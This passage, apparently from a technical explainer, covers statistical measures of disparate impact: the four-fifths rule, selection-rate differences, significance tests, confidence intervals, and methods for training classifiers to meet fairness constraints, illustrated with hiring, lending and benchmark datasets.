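Lowering the cutoff can reduce the failure ratio even if the disadvantaged group fails at least as often at every cutoff. Schield considers that condition sufficient for the ratio to rise. Suppose 20% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group fail a test, but most of those failing in the disadvantaged group miss by only a mark or two. A slightly lower cutoff might leave 10% and 12% failing. The failure ratio would fall from 2 to 1.2, and the success ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.98, so both would move towards parity.

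The pattern holds if members of the disadvantaged group become steadily more common, relative to the other group, as scores fall. The people who still fail after the cutoff drops are the lowest scorers, and under this condition the disadvantaged group is most over-represented among them. Bell curves with equal spreads meet the condition, but if the spreads differ, it fails at one end of the scale.

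The argument also assumes that only the cutoff changes. Scanlan acknowledges that a different test might move both ratios closer to 1. If 80% of the advantaged group still passed but 70% of the disadvantaged group passed instead of 63%, the success ratio would rise from 0.79 to 0.88 and the failure ratio would fall from 1.85 to 1.5.

Real policies can produce the pattern too. Schield describes how public schools in St. Paul, Minnesota, began suspending students for fewer kinds of behaviour. The suspension rate fell by 37% for Black students and 44% for white students, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose. Schield reports an increase from 6.2 to 7.6, although cuts of those sizes would raise a ratio of 6.2 only to about 7.

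Scanlan's main complaint is about mortgage regulators. From 1994, US agencies encouraged lenders to relax their criteria, but judged them by the ratio of the rejection rate for minority applicants to the rate for other applicants. The lenders that relaxed their criteria most would therefore tend to look the most discriminatory. This is a good reason not to rank lenders by rejection ratios when their overall approval rates differ, but it doesn't show that any particular gap is harmless or justified.

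Scanlan suggests estimating how far apart the two groups' averages would have to be, in standard deviations, to produce the observed rates. This gives about half a standard deviation for both cutoffs in the test example, which fits the idea that the groups themselves haven't changed. The method assumes a bell curve, and Schield objects that real data need not follow one. The Boston drug tests also give about half a standard deviation, but there is no obvious reason why traces of cocaine in hair should follow a bell curve. The estimate also leaves out a real improvement in the test example, where failures in the disadvantaged group fell from 37 to 13 in every 100 people.

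### Classifiers that predict something bad

In machine learning, a "positive" prediction assigns whichever class the developer coded as 1. In lending data, that class is often loan default, so a higher positive prediction rate is worse for a group. A developer who applies the four-fifths rule without checking the coding can get the direction of the disparity wrong.

This could easily happen with the two lending models from the previous section, because Narla calculated each ratio for a fixed pair of groups. A test that fails only ratios below 0.8 would pass the model for customers of the online lender Lending Club, even though its ratio of 2.78 means that it flagged low-income borrowers more often. The same test would fail the agricultural model, with its ratio of 0.65, and suggest that partnerships were worse off, although the model flagged corporations more often. Narla therefore treats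 ratios above 1 as adverse in both cases.

Prule is below 0.8 for both models, but its value depends on whether the auditor counts the people the model flags or the people it clears. If the lowest and highest income quarters had the most extreme rates, the Lending Club model flagged about 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 1.4% of the highest. It therefore cleared about 96.2% and 98.6%, which gives a prule of 0.98.

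Narla's adjustment brought prule on flagged borrowers close to parity and left prule on cleared borrowers at roughly 0.98. Neither ratio shows that the share of borrowers the model cleared fell from more than 96% to about 60%.

Scanlan's pattern may also explain part of the original disparity. In the data, borrowers in the lowest income quarter defaulted 1.44 times as often as those in the highest, and Narla concludes that the model amplified this gap. But about 20% of borrowers defaulted, while the model flagged fewer than 4%. The ratio between two groups' rates tends to be larger when the outcome is rarer, so the ratio of flag rates would probably have exceeded 1.44 even if the model had ranked borrowers without exaggerating the difference between income groups.

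### Choosing which outcome to count

An auditor should choose which outcome to count before calculating anything, to avoid picking the one that gives the preferred answer. An audit for a particular rule should use that rule's definition. Under the federal guidelines, an employer's hiring rates are selection rates, although exclusions are also worth checking when nearly everyone passes.

Where no rule applies, a sensible approach is to count the outcome that the practice singles people out for. The auditor should compare the share of each group that receives money from a grant programme, or that a drug test or fraud check flags for punishment or investigation. These are usually also the rarer outcomes, for which a ratio near 1 is more informative. But a ratio based on a rare outcome may depend on a few cases, so the auditor should publish the counts alongside it.

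For many exams and loans, neither outcome is rare and there is no obvious choice of which to count. The auditor can then report the ratio for each outcome, together with both groups' rates. With a classifier, the auditor also needs to find out what happens after a prediction. A default flag might lead to a rejection, a higher interest rate or a manual review, which affect borrowers very differently.

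Other outcomes may matter more than approval and rejection. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) notes that traditional fair-lending analysis compares interest rates as well as approval rates. Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender, paid $335 million to settle discrimination claims, including a claim that it placed minority borrowers in subprime rather than prime loans more often than white borrowers. Those borrowers had all received loans, so an auditor who counted only approvals and rejections would have missed the disparity.

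## Sampling error in the ratio and the difference

A selection rate describes one set of applicants. Auditors usually want to know about the process itself, such as whether it would favour the same group next year or whether the gap was due to chance. For that purpose, the observed rates are estimates of the process's long-run rates, so prule and the CV difference are estimates too. These estimates are less reliable when the groups are smaller.

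Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, point out that sampling error would not matter to someone who used a selection test once and cared only about the people who took it. Few employers are in that position, and even a one-off process can involve luck, such as which interviewer an applicant gets.

### A small sample and a large one

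Suppose a small employer selects 20 of 40 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B. A larger employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 from group A and 4,800 of 10,000 from group B. The small employer has a prule of 0.60 and a CV difference of 20 percentage points. The larger one has a prule of 0.96 and a difference of 2 points.

Although the small employer looks far worse, selecting one more person from group B would have raised that group's rate to 40% and prule to 0.80, enough to pass the 80%-rule. At the large employer, one more selection would raise prule by only 0.0002. The federal guidelines' exception for small numbers is meant for cases like the small employer's.

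The usual way to check whether chance could explain a gap is the two-proportion z-test. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and q is the overall selection rate, then

z = (a − b) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)].

The denominator is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce when both groups have the same true rate. At the small employer, q is 23/50, or 0.46, so the standard error is 0.176 and z is 0.20/0.176, or about 1.1. At the large employer, the standard error is 0.0071 and z is about 2.8.

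If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, and a gap that puts z outside that range is conventionally called statistically significant. By this test, the large employer's gap of 2 points is significant and the small employer's gap of 20 points isn't. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true rates are equal. It is about 0.005 for the large employer and 0.26 for the small one. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the true rates are equal.

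### Fisher's exact test

The z-test relies on a bell-curve approximation. A common rule of thumb is that each group should have at least five expected selections and five expected rejections, and group B at the small employer falls just short. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible outcomes directly.

The small employer selected 23 of 50 people. If group membership made no difference, every possible set of 23 people would be equally likely, and the probability of selecting exactly k people from group B would be

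C(10, k) × C(40, 23 − k) / C(50, 23),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding the probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.22. An employer that drew 23 names from a hat would therefore select three or fewer people from group B about 22% of the time. A two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely or less likely outcomes in the other direction, here seven or more selections from group B, which raises the p-value to 0.31.

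The small employer may still be treating the groups unequally. If the true rates were exactly 50% and 30%, a z-test on groups of 40 and 10 would detect the gap only about one time in five, a probability called the power of the test. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests and found significance testing of limited value in small samples because its power was low. Cascio and Aguinis therefore warn against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no disparity.

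### An interval for the ratio

A confidence interval is more informative than a yes-or-no test because it gives a range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. For the CV difference, the usual 95% interval is

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n_A + b(1 − b)/n_B].

The ratio needs different treatment because it can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so its estimates are lopsided in small samples. Taking the natural logarithm makes them more symmetric. The standard error of ln(b/a) is approximately

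s = √[(1 − b)/(n_B × b) + (1 − a)/(n_A × a)],

and converting back from logarithms gives an interval from (b/a) × e^(−1.96s) to (b/a) × e^(1.96s). For the small employer, s is 0.51 and the interval runs from about 0.22 to 1.62. The upper limit exceeds 1, which prule itself never does, because the calculation keeps group B's rate in the numerator throughout. A true ratio of 1.62 would mean that the process favours group B.

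A direct interval skips the logarithm and uses (b/a) × (1 ± 1.96s). For the small employer this gives 0.00 to 1.20, and with slightly smaller numbers the lower limit would be negative. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) recommends the direct interval except for samples of roughly 50 or fewer, where it found the method erratic. One of its reasons is that courts prefer the more conservative method. Housing cases usually compare rejection rates, so the claimant needs the ratio's lower limit to be high, and the direct method's lower limit is always below the logarithmic method's.

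This argument reverses for selection rates, because a claimant then needs the upper limit to be low. The direct method also gives a lower upper limit than the logarithmic method, so the logarithmic interval is more conservative. Another advantage of the logarithmic interval is that swapping the groups inverts both limits.

### Testing for parity and testing against 0.8

The hypotheses b/a = 1 and a − b = 0 both mean that the true rates are equal, so one z-test serves for both measures. Approximate methods can still disagree in borderline cases. The housing article compared the incomes of Black and white households in all 50 states, using five income ranges and six significance levels, and found conflicts between the difference test and the logarithmic interval in 21 of 1,500 cases. All 21 had small samples.

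A test against four-fifths is a different matter. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a CV difference of 0.2a, which varies with the higher rate, so the ordinary z-test can't test for it. One test that can is

z = (b − 0.8a) / √[b(1 − b)/n_B + 0.64 × a(1 − a)/n_A].

The company with 1,000 applicants from the earlier sections shows why the distinction matters. It appears in the second row of this table.

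| Selected from B and from A | z for parity | b/a | 95% interval | CV difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10, 20 of 40 | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.22 to 1.62 | 20 points | −12 to 52 points |
| 120 of 400, 240 of 600 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.90 | 10 points | 4 to 16 points |
| 4,800 of 10,000, 5,000 of 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 points |

The company's gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and its observed ratio is below 0.8. But its true ratio could easily be above 0.8, because the interval extends to 0.90 and the test against four-fifths gives a z of only −0.7. The large employer's true ratio is almost certainly below 1 and well above 0.8.

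People sometimes confuse the two hypotheses by showing that a gap is significant and then treating the observed ratio as the true size of the disparity. In the housing article's example, a policy affects 60% of a sample of 200 people from one group and 48% of 257 from another. The difference is significant, and the ratio is 1.25, the usual threshold in housing cases. But the lower confidence limit for the ratio is only 1.04, so the data don't show that the true ratio reaches 1.25.

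In the same example, the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap slightly, although a direct test of the difference is significant. Overlapping intervals can therefore mislead, and it is better to compare two rates by calculating an interval for the difference between them.

### False alarms and missed disparities

Because the four-fifths rule ignores sample size, it often indicates adverse impact where none exists. Suppose 200 people apply for 60 places, 24 of them from a minority group, and the employer chooses at random. The minority group's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the majority's about one time in five. With ten times as many applicants and places, this happens only about 3% of the time.

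Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated more realistic conditions, in which employers put applicants through two assessments in succession. In the first set of simulations, the two groups had identical distributions of scores, so every violation of the 4/5ths rule was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, and selection rates of 10% or 30%, the false-alarm rate was between 10% and 35%.

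They then counted a violation only if the gap was also statistically significant. They used Fisher's test for pools of 200 and 400 applicants and a chi-square test, which is equivalent to a two-sided z-test here, for pools of 2,000. This removed many of the false alarms.

The second set of simulations used score differences typical of real selection methods. Employers that gave a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the rule about 75% of the time. Adding a significance test reduced violations somewhat, but that isn't clearly an improvement here. The groups' scores did differ in these simulations, so some of the violations the test removed were probably real disparities in samples too small to confirm them.

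Morris and Lobsenz identified this weakness in 2000. According to the housing article, they compared a test of the difference with a test based on the logarithm of the ratio and found that both had low power at the conventional 5% level. They suggested a more lenient significance level or a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in only one direction, but they mainly proposed reporting the ratio with a confidence interval.

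An employer can also estimate the risk before it hires anyone. In *The Risk of Adverse Impact in Selections Based on a Test*, De Corte and Lievens worked out the exact distribution of the ratio when an employer selects the highest scorers on a test, given the average gap between the groups' scores.

### Confidence intervals for classifiers

Machine-learning papers have often reported the ratio as a single number. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) derives the direct large-sample interval described above and applies it to three common data sets.

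The German Credit data contain 1,000 bank customers, of whom 963 were foreign workers and 37 were not. Besse and colleagues report a ratio of 0.77 for origin, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. They conclude that the data can't show discrimination, because the ratio is not significantly below 0.8. But the interval excludes 1, which is good evidence of some disparity. The Themis-ml tutorial from FAccT gives the same gap as a difference of 19.9 points, with an interval from 4.9 to 34.9, which excludes zero.

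The uncertainty comes mostly from the smaller group. The tutorial's figures imply that 33 of the 37 people in this group were good credit risks. If one of those 33 had been a bad risk, the ratio would have risen to just above 0.8.

The conclusion also depends on the starting assumption. In their formal test, Besse and colleagues assume that the ratio is no higher than the threshold unless the data show otherwise, so whoever defends the classifier needs evidence that it is higher. The German ratio would not pass that test either, because the data can't show whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. A report that gives the result of only one of the two tests will sound more conclusive than it should.

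In the much larger Adult census data, women's rate of high incomes was 0.36 times men's, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.39. A logistic regression classifier lowered the ratio to 0.25 (0.21 to 0.30), while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave 0.32 (0.27 to 0.37). Besse and colleagues write that both classifiers increased the disparity. The evidence is strong for logistic regression but fairly weak for the random forest, whose interval overlaps with that of the original data.

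Removing sex and origin from the inputs changed the ratios for sex only slightly, to 0.27 and 0.32, which Besse and colleagues do not consider a significant improvement. They are probably right, but if both versions of a classifier made predictions for the same people, a test based on the predictions that changed would be more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals. These intervals also leave out the variation from training a classifier on a different split of the data.

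The third data set covers 7,214 offenders and includes their scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The ratio between racial groups was 0.76 for actual reoffending (0.72 to 0.81) and 0.71 for the score (0.68 to 0.74). Besse and colleagues call the level of discrimination low even though the interval for the score lies entirely below 0.8, so people can disagree about how large a gap matters even when the estimate is precise.

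### When every gap is significant

With a large enough sample, any gap, however small, is statistically significant. For fixed selection rates and group proportions, z grows with the square root of the number of applicants. Rates of 50% and 48% give a z of 0.3 with 100 people in each group and 28 with a million in each, and the result becomes significant at about 4,800 per group. Prule is 0.96 and the CV difference is 2 percentage points at every sample size.

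Ranking disparities by their p-values is therefore a mistake. The large employer has the smaller p-value because it has more applicants, not because it treats group B worse. Practical significance must be judged separately. The Labor Department's office for federal contractors, the OFCCP, defined it as whether a disparity "reflects meaningful harm to the disfavored group", according to Ruland in *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance*.

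In 2020, the OFCCP published two rough scales for making that judgement, which the housing article summarises:

| Likelihood of finding practical significance | Ratio of selection rates | Difference in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely or very unlikely | Above 0.8 | 2 points or less |
| Likely | 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 to 5 points |
| Very likely | Below 0.7 | More than 5 points |

The difference was mainly a check on the ratio when few people are selected. For example, selection rates of 5% and 3.5% give a ratio of 0.70 but a difference of only 1.5 percentage points. The office could still depart from both scales at its discretion.

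Murphy and Jacobs, in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, would put more weight on standard research measures of effect size, such as the percentage of variance explained. For a two-by-two table, the share of variance explained is z² divided by the total number of people, which corrects for sample size. Group membership explains 2.6% of the variance in decisions at the small employer and 0.04% at the large one.

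But this measure can make a serious disparity in a rare outcome look trivial. In the Boston drug tests, race explains only about 0.4% of the variance in results, even though Black officers tested positive 4.7 times as often as white officers.

### Combining size and significance

A common approach requires both a low ratio and a statistically significant difference. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) applies this to pymetrics, a company whose algorithm recommended applicants to many employers. The paper counts adverse impact when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. It tests each position separately because an average across all positions could hide a disparity in some of them.

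Testing positions separately leaves fewer applicants in each test and creates more chances for a false alarm. If two groups had equal underlying selection rates in all of 1,000 positions, about 25 positions would still show a significantly lower rate for one particular group. The study therefore also reports results after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results.

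The combined rule also doesn't show that the true ratio is below 0.8. The company with 1,000 applicants meets both conditions, yet its interval extends to 0.90. To show that the true ratio is below 0.8, an auditor would need the whole interval to lie below 0.8, which would rarely happen with small employers' data. For most purposes it seems better to publish the counts, the ratio and the difference, with an interval for each measure, so that readers can see how large or small the gap might be.

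Intervals can also show which conclusions are more likely to change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models with different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and checked whether each gap stayed on the same side of a 0.05 limit. In one comparison, the gap crossed the limit in 6 of the 17 cases where the original interval contained 0.05, and in none of the 43 where it did not.

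Even a significant result may not apply beyond the test. *AgentFairBench* (2026) examined whether AI agents make different decisions about people whose names suggest different races and sexes. The ratio was below 0.8 in only one of 34 comparisons, where a model selected 50.0% of candidates with names suggesting white men and 64.6% of those with names suggesting Black women. This comparison was one of four that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But the benchmark used only 24 invented profiles, which the researchers chose deliberately, so they treat the ratio as a screening result, not a finding about a system in use.

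### Small and intersectional groups

Sampling error is worst when auditors divide people by several attributes at once, as New York City's hiring law requires. Suppose each of 20 subgroups has 50 people and a true selection rate of 30%. By chance alone, the highest observed rate would typically be about 42% and the lowest about 18%. The lowest rate divided by the highest would then be around 0.43, even though the process treats all the subgroups equally.

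Standard methods can also fail in very small subgroups. If an employer selects none of the five applicants in a subgroup, the logarithm of the ratio is undefined. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, doesn't help. Every resample of five rejections gives a selection rate of zero, so the bootstrap would suggest no uncertainty about that rate.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes bell-curve methods for large subgroups and Bayesian methods for small ones, an approach that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also presents. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before seeing the data, and updates it with the observed counts. A computer then draws many pairs of rates from the updated distribution and calculates the difference for each pair.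 The middle 95% of these differences form a credible interval.

For the small employer, a prior that treats every selection rate as equally plausible gives an interval for the difference from about −14 to 44 points, and an 86% probability that group B's true rate is lower than group A's. For the subgroup with five rejections, the same prior gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 39%. These results are easier to interpret than p-values, but with so few people they depend heavily on the prior. An auditor should state the prior and check whether another reasonable choice changes the result.

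Another option is shrinkage, which replaces each subgroup's observed value with a weighted average of that value and the overall mean. The observed values of smaller subgroups usually get less weight, so they move further towards the mean. *MESD* (2026) uses shrinkage to compare how stable a model's explanations are across intersectional subgroups, and the same method could apply to selection rates. It would reduce the extreme ratios that chance produces, but it would also understate real disadvantage in small subgroups.

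## Training classifiers to meet either measure

Developers can build prule or the CV difference into a classifier's training, as well as use them to check its decisions afterwards. *Fairness Constraints* describes tests of such methods on the Adult census and bank marketing data sets from earlier sections. The favourable outcome is earning more than $50,000 a year in the first and taking out a deposit in the second.

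| Data | Group | People | Favourable outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 9,539 | 31.2% |
| Adult | Women | 14,695 | 1,669 | 11.4% |
| Bank | Under 25 or over 60 | 1,978 | 670 | 33.9% |
| Bank | 25 to 60 | 39,210 | 3,970 | 10.1% |

The labels in the Adult data have a prule of 0.36 and a CV difference of 19.9 points, and those in the bank data have a prule of 0.30 and a CV difference of 23.7 points. A classifier that predicted every label correctly would reproduce these gaps, so any classifier that meets the 80%-rule on these data must get some labels wrong. Meeting the rule in the Adult data with the fewest errors would mean predicting high incomes for another 2,005 women, or 4.4% of everyone in the data. Reducing the CV difference to 10 points would take 1,454 such errors, or 3.2%. Real classifiers already make many mistakes, so a limit on either measure can reduce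 their accuracy by less than this.

### Two naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier starts with the share of people who have the favourable outcome and adjusts it for each fact about a person. It treats the facts as unrelated to each other among people with the same outcome. In the most successful of their three methods, Calders and Verwer trained one such classifier on men and another on women, then adjusted the two starting shares until the groups' selection rates matched. Kamishima and colleagues set out the procedure, which works as follows on the Adult data:

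1. Count the men and women with high and low incomes in the training data.
2. Classify everyone and subtract the women's selection rate from the men's. Stop if the result is zero or less.
3. Compare the number of high-income predictions with the number of high incomes in the training data.
4. If there are too few predictions, increase the count of high-income women by 1% of the number of low-income men, and reduce the count of low-income women by the same amount.
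5. Otherwise, reduce the count of high-income men by 1% of the number of high-income women, and increase the count of low-income men by the same amount.
6. Recalculate the starting shares from the new counts and return to step 2.

With the counts above, the first use of step 4 would add 1% of 20,988, or about 210, to the count of 1,669 high-income women. The starting share of women with high incomes would rise from 11.4% to 12.8%, and the classifier's odds that a given woman has a high income would rise by 14%. Nobody's record would change, but some women just below the threshold would now pass it. The first use of step 5 would make a smaller change, removing only about 17 from the count of 9,539 high-income men.

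Step 3 keeps the number of favourable predictions close to the number in the training data. When that total is fixed and the same group always has the lower selection rate, the two measures rank results in the same order. The procedure therefore raises prule even though it calculates only the difference. Each change made in steps 4 and 5 also improves both measures, because it moves one group's selection rate towards the other's and leaves the other rate unchanged.

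The two measures give different stopping points for relabeling. This table shows the effect of moving high-income labels from men to women in the Adult data, keeping their total at 11,208.

| Labels moved | Men | Women | CV difference | prule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.2% | 11.4% | 19.9 points | 0.36 |
| 982 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 10.0 points | 0.64 |
| 1,448 | 26.5% | 21.2% | 5.3 points | 0.80 |
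| 1,973 | 24.8% | 24.8% | 0 points | 1.00 |

A developer who stopped at a difference of 10 points would be only about two-thirds of the way to meeting the 80%-rule.

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on a subset of 15,696 people from the Adult data. It predicted high incomes for 23.4% of them, almost exactly the 23.5% in the training data, and the CV difference was zero to three decimal places. Accuracy was 82.5%, slightly better than the 82.0% of an ordinary naive Bayes classifier. The ordinary classifier had predicted high incomes for 32.3% of people, so the gain probably came from correcting that excess. On a Dutch census data set, where the ordinary classifier already made about the right number of positive predictions, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.7%.

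The original method handles only two groups. *Fairness-aware Naive Bayes Classifier for Data with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Boulitsakis-Logothetis, 2022) extends it to any number by adjusting the groups with the highest and lowest rates at each step. Only groups the user has labelled as privileged can lose favourable predictions. The paper notes that the procedure could stop once it meets the four-fifths rule instead of continuing to parity. It also describes a version for differential fairness that ignores the total number of favourable predictions, so the two measures are no longer guaranteed to rank its results in the same order.

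### Limiting the covariance

Most classifiers have no starting shares to adjust. Logistic regression, for example, gives each characteristic a weight and selects a person if the weighted sum is above zero. Training usually changes the weights in small steps that reduce errors.

Prule is hard to optimise by adjusting a classifier's weights in small steps. A small change in the weights may move the decision boundary without anyone crossing it, which leaves prule unchanged and gives the algorithm no indication of which direction to try. Prule is also a non-convex function of the weights, so an algorithm can reach a point that no small change improves and still be far from the best solution. The CV difference has the same problems because it depends on the same counts of people on each side of the boundary.

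*Fairness Constraints* therefore limits a smoother quantity, the covariance mentioned earlier between group membership and signed distance from the boundary:

covariance = (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ.

Here N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to a group and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is that group's share of the population. The distance dᵢ is positive for people the classifier selects and negative for those it rejects. In the paper's linear classifiers, dᵢ is the weighted sum of a person's characteristics.

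Training then means solving this problem:

minimise the loss, subject to −c ≤ covariance ≤ c.

The loss is the penalty for poor predictions, which training would minimise even without the constraint, and c is a limit that the developer chooses. The problem stays convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently. Group membership is used only in the training constraint, so the finished classifier doesn't need data on anyone's sex or race.

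*Fairness Constraints* reports that prule was higher in its experiments when the limit c was lower, but it derives no formula connecting the two. The practical way to find a value of c that gives a prule of 0.8 is to train classifiers with several values and calculate prule for each.

The paper also reverses the problem for developers who can accept only a certain loss of accuracy:

minimise |covariance|, subject to loss ≤ (1 + γ) × the lowest possible loss.

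If γ is 0.1, the loss can be at most 10% higher than it would be without regard to fairness. This limit applies to loss on the training data, which is related to accuracy but not identical to it. Developers can also set a separate γ for each person. The paper used this option to protect people in the favoured group whom the original classifier had accepted, and found that it reduced accuracy more for the same prule.

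The experiments split each data set five times, using 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing. Compared with a logistic regression with a fairness penalty, developed by Kamishima's group, the constrained classifiers did slightly better on the Adult data and slightly worse on the bank data. A third approach, which changed how often each kind of person appeared in the training data, never reached a prule of 0.8.

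### Why zero covariance is not parity

The covariance is zero when the two groups have the same average distance from the boundary. Their selection rates can still differ, because those depend on how many people are on each side. Suppose group A has four members at distances of −1, −1, −1 and 3, and group B has four at 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero. But the classifier selects one person from group A and three from group B, which gives a prule of 0.33 and a CV difference of 50 points.

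Equal selection rates don't guarantee zero covariance either, because groups with equal rates can still differ in how far their accepted members are from the boundary. *Fairness Constraints* states that if selection rates are equal, the covariance will be approximately zero in a large enough training set, which is often roughly true.

Whether a classifier meets the covariance limit also depends on the scale of its weights. Halving every weight in a logistic regression halves the covariance but leaves everyone on the same side of the boundary. Training can therefore achieve part of the required reduction in covariance by moving predicted probabilities closer to 0.5, without changing any decisions.

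Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, made the general objection that a good result on a substitute measure does not guarantee a good result on the real one. Kamishima and colleagues later measured how far the two results can differ under a related constraint, which makes a classifier's predicted probabilities independent of group membership. They illustrated the problem with a small model of two groups and a single test.

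Suppose 40% of each group deserve selection. In the first group, 50% of deserving people and 20% of the others pass the test. In the second, the figures are 40% and 30%. Someone who passes has a 62.5% chance of being deserving in the first group and a 47% chance in the second. Anyone who fails has a chance below 50% in both groups. The average predicted probability is 40% in both groups, as independence requires. But a classifier that selects people whose probability is at least 50% will select everyone who passed in the first group, which is 32% of its members, and nobody in the second.

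Real data gave similar results. A naive Bayes classifier whose probabilities were independent of sex still had a CV difference of 16.0 points on the Adult data and 34.6 points on the Dutch data, compared with 15.9 points for an ordinary naive Bayes classifier on the Dutch data. When Kamishima and colleagues instead made the classifier's actual decisions independent of sex, the difference was 0.2 points on both data sets. They did not test the covariance constraint, but it has the same weakness because it also controls scores rather than decisions.

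In one of their results, training improved the CV difference but worsened prule, which they do not calculate. An ordinary logistic regression predicted high incomes for 18.5% of people in the Adult data, with a CV difference of 17.2 points. Adding a penalty for dependence between sex and the predicted probabilities cut the difference to 5.6 points, well within the common cutoff of 10 points, but the classifier then predicted high incomes for only 5.0% of people.

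When group sizes are fixed, prule rises only if the CV difference falls by a larger proportion than the overall selection rate. Here the difference fell by 67% and the overall rate by 73%, so prule must have fallen, even though the penalty looks successful by the CV difference alone. If women made up about a third of the subset, as they do in the full data, prule fell from roughly 0.3 to below 0.2.

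### Both tests as linear constraints

The 80%-rule looks harder to work with than a limit on the CV difference because it contains a division. But multiplying both sides of b/a ≥ 0.8 by a removes it. If ε is the largest acceptable difference, the two tests become

b − 0.8a ≥ 0 and a − b ≤ ε.

Both constraints are linear in the selection rates, meaning they only multiply the rates by constants and add the results. If either group might have the higher rate, the developer writes each constraint twice, swapping the groups the second time. The overall selection rate is a weighted average of a and b, so the developer can also fix it with a third linear constraint and rule out the kind of collapse just described.

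Linearity is especially useful for a randomised classifier, which picks one of several ordinary classifiers at random for each decision. Its selection rate for each group is an average of their rates for that group. Suppose one classifier selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and another selects 20% of A and 30% of B. Their prule ratios are 0.60 and 0.67, so both fail the 80%-rule. Using each half the time gives rates of 35% and 30%, a prule of 0.86 and a difference of 5 points.

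The constraints are linear in the rates but not in the classifier's weights, because each rate depends on how many people fall on one side of the decision boundary. The methods below address this by turning the constraints into penalties.

### Charging for selections

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to meet such constraints using any training algorithm that accepts a separate cost for each possible mistake. In outline, their method has five steps:

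1. Train a classifier in the usual way, with a cost of 1 for each mistake.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
3. Add a charge for selecting members of a group whose rate is too high, and a discount for a group whose rate is too low.
4. Train another classifier with the new costs.
5. Repeat, averaging the classifiers trained so far, until changing the classifier or the charges would make almost no difference.

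For the company with 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, the method might add 0.10 to the loss for each person selected from group A. It would then subtract 0.15 for each person selected from group B, so that the two adjustments balance across the population (0.6 × 0.10 = 0.4 × 0.15). If p is the probability that an applicant deserves selection, selecting them has an expected loss of 1 − p, plus 0.10 in group A or minus 0.15 in group B, and rejecting them has an expected loss of p. A classifier that knew each applicant's group would therefore select people from group A when p is above 55% and people from group B when p is above 42.5%, instead of using 50% for everyone.

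The same method can handle the 80%-rule, although Agarwal and colleagues apply it to parity and to error rates. The constraint becomes b − 0.8a ≥ 0, which gives group A's higher rate a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, so the charge for group A is four-fifths as large. If group B's discount stays the same, group A's charge falls to 0.08 and its threshold to 54%. A limit on the ratio therefore relies a little less on rejecting people from the favoured group. Raising both groups' rates by the same number of points improves the ratio but not the difference.

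The tolerance in Agarwal and colleagues' method limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, not from the other group's rate, so a tolerance of 5 points allows a gap of more than 5 points between the groups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation software, notes that in one version the gap can be up to twice the tolerance. It can be that large only if the groups are equal in size. For the company, where group B's rate is further from the overall rate, the largest possible gap is 5/0.6, or 8.3 points.

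The method of Agarwal and colleagues usually produces a randomised classifier, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. They also describe a grid search, which tries many combinations of penalty weights and returns a single ordinary classifier. It is practical for two groups, but four groups would require a search in three dimensions. In either version, the guarantee for new data is weaker for small groups because the training data gives less certain estimates of their selection rates.

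They tested the method on four data sets, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. Most of the methods they compared greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, though accuracy fell more on the Dutch data. Their method generally matched or beat the others. Adjusting the decision thresholds after training brought the gap close to zero but sometimes caused more errors, and it required knowing each person's group when making decisions.

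Menon and Williamson reach similar thresholds by another route. They treat each decision as a guess about group membership, in which selection means "group A" and rejection means "group B". The guess is wrong for the share of group A that the classifier rejects, 1 − a, and for the share of group B that it selects, b. The CV difference is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates. The 80%-rule also becomes a condition on the errors, but with unequal weights:

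(4/9)(1 − a) + (5/9)b ≥ 4/9.

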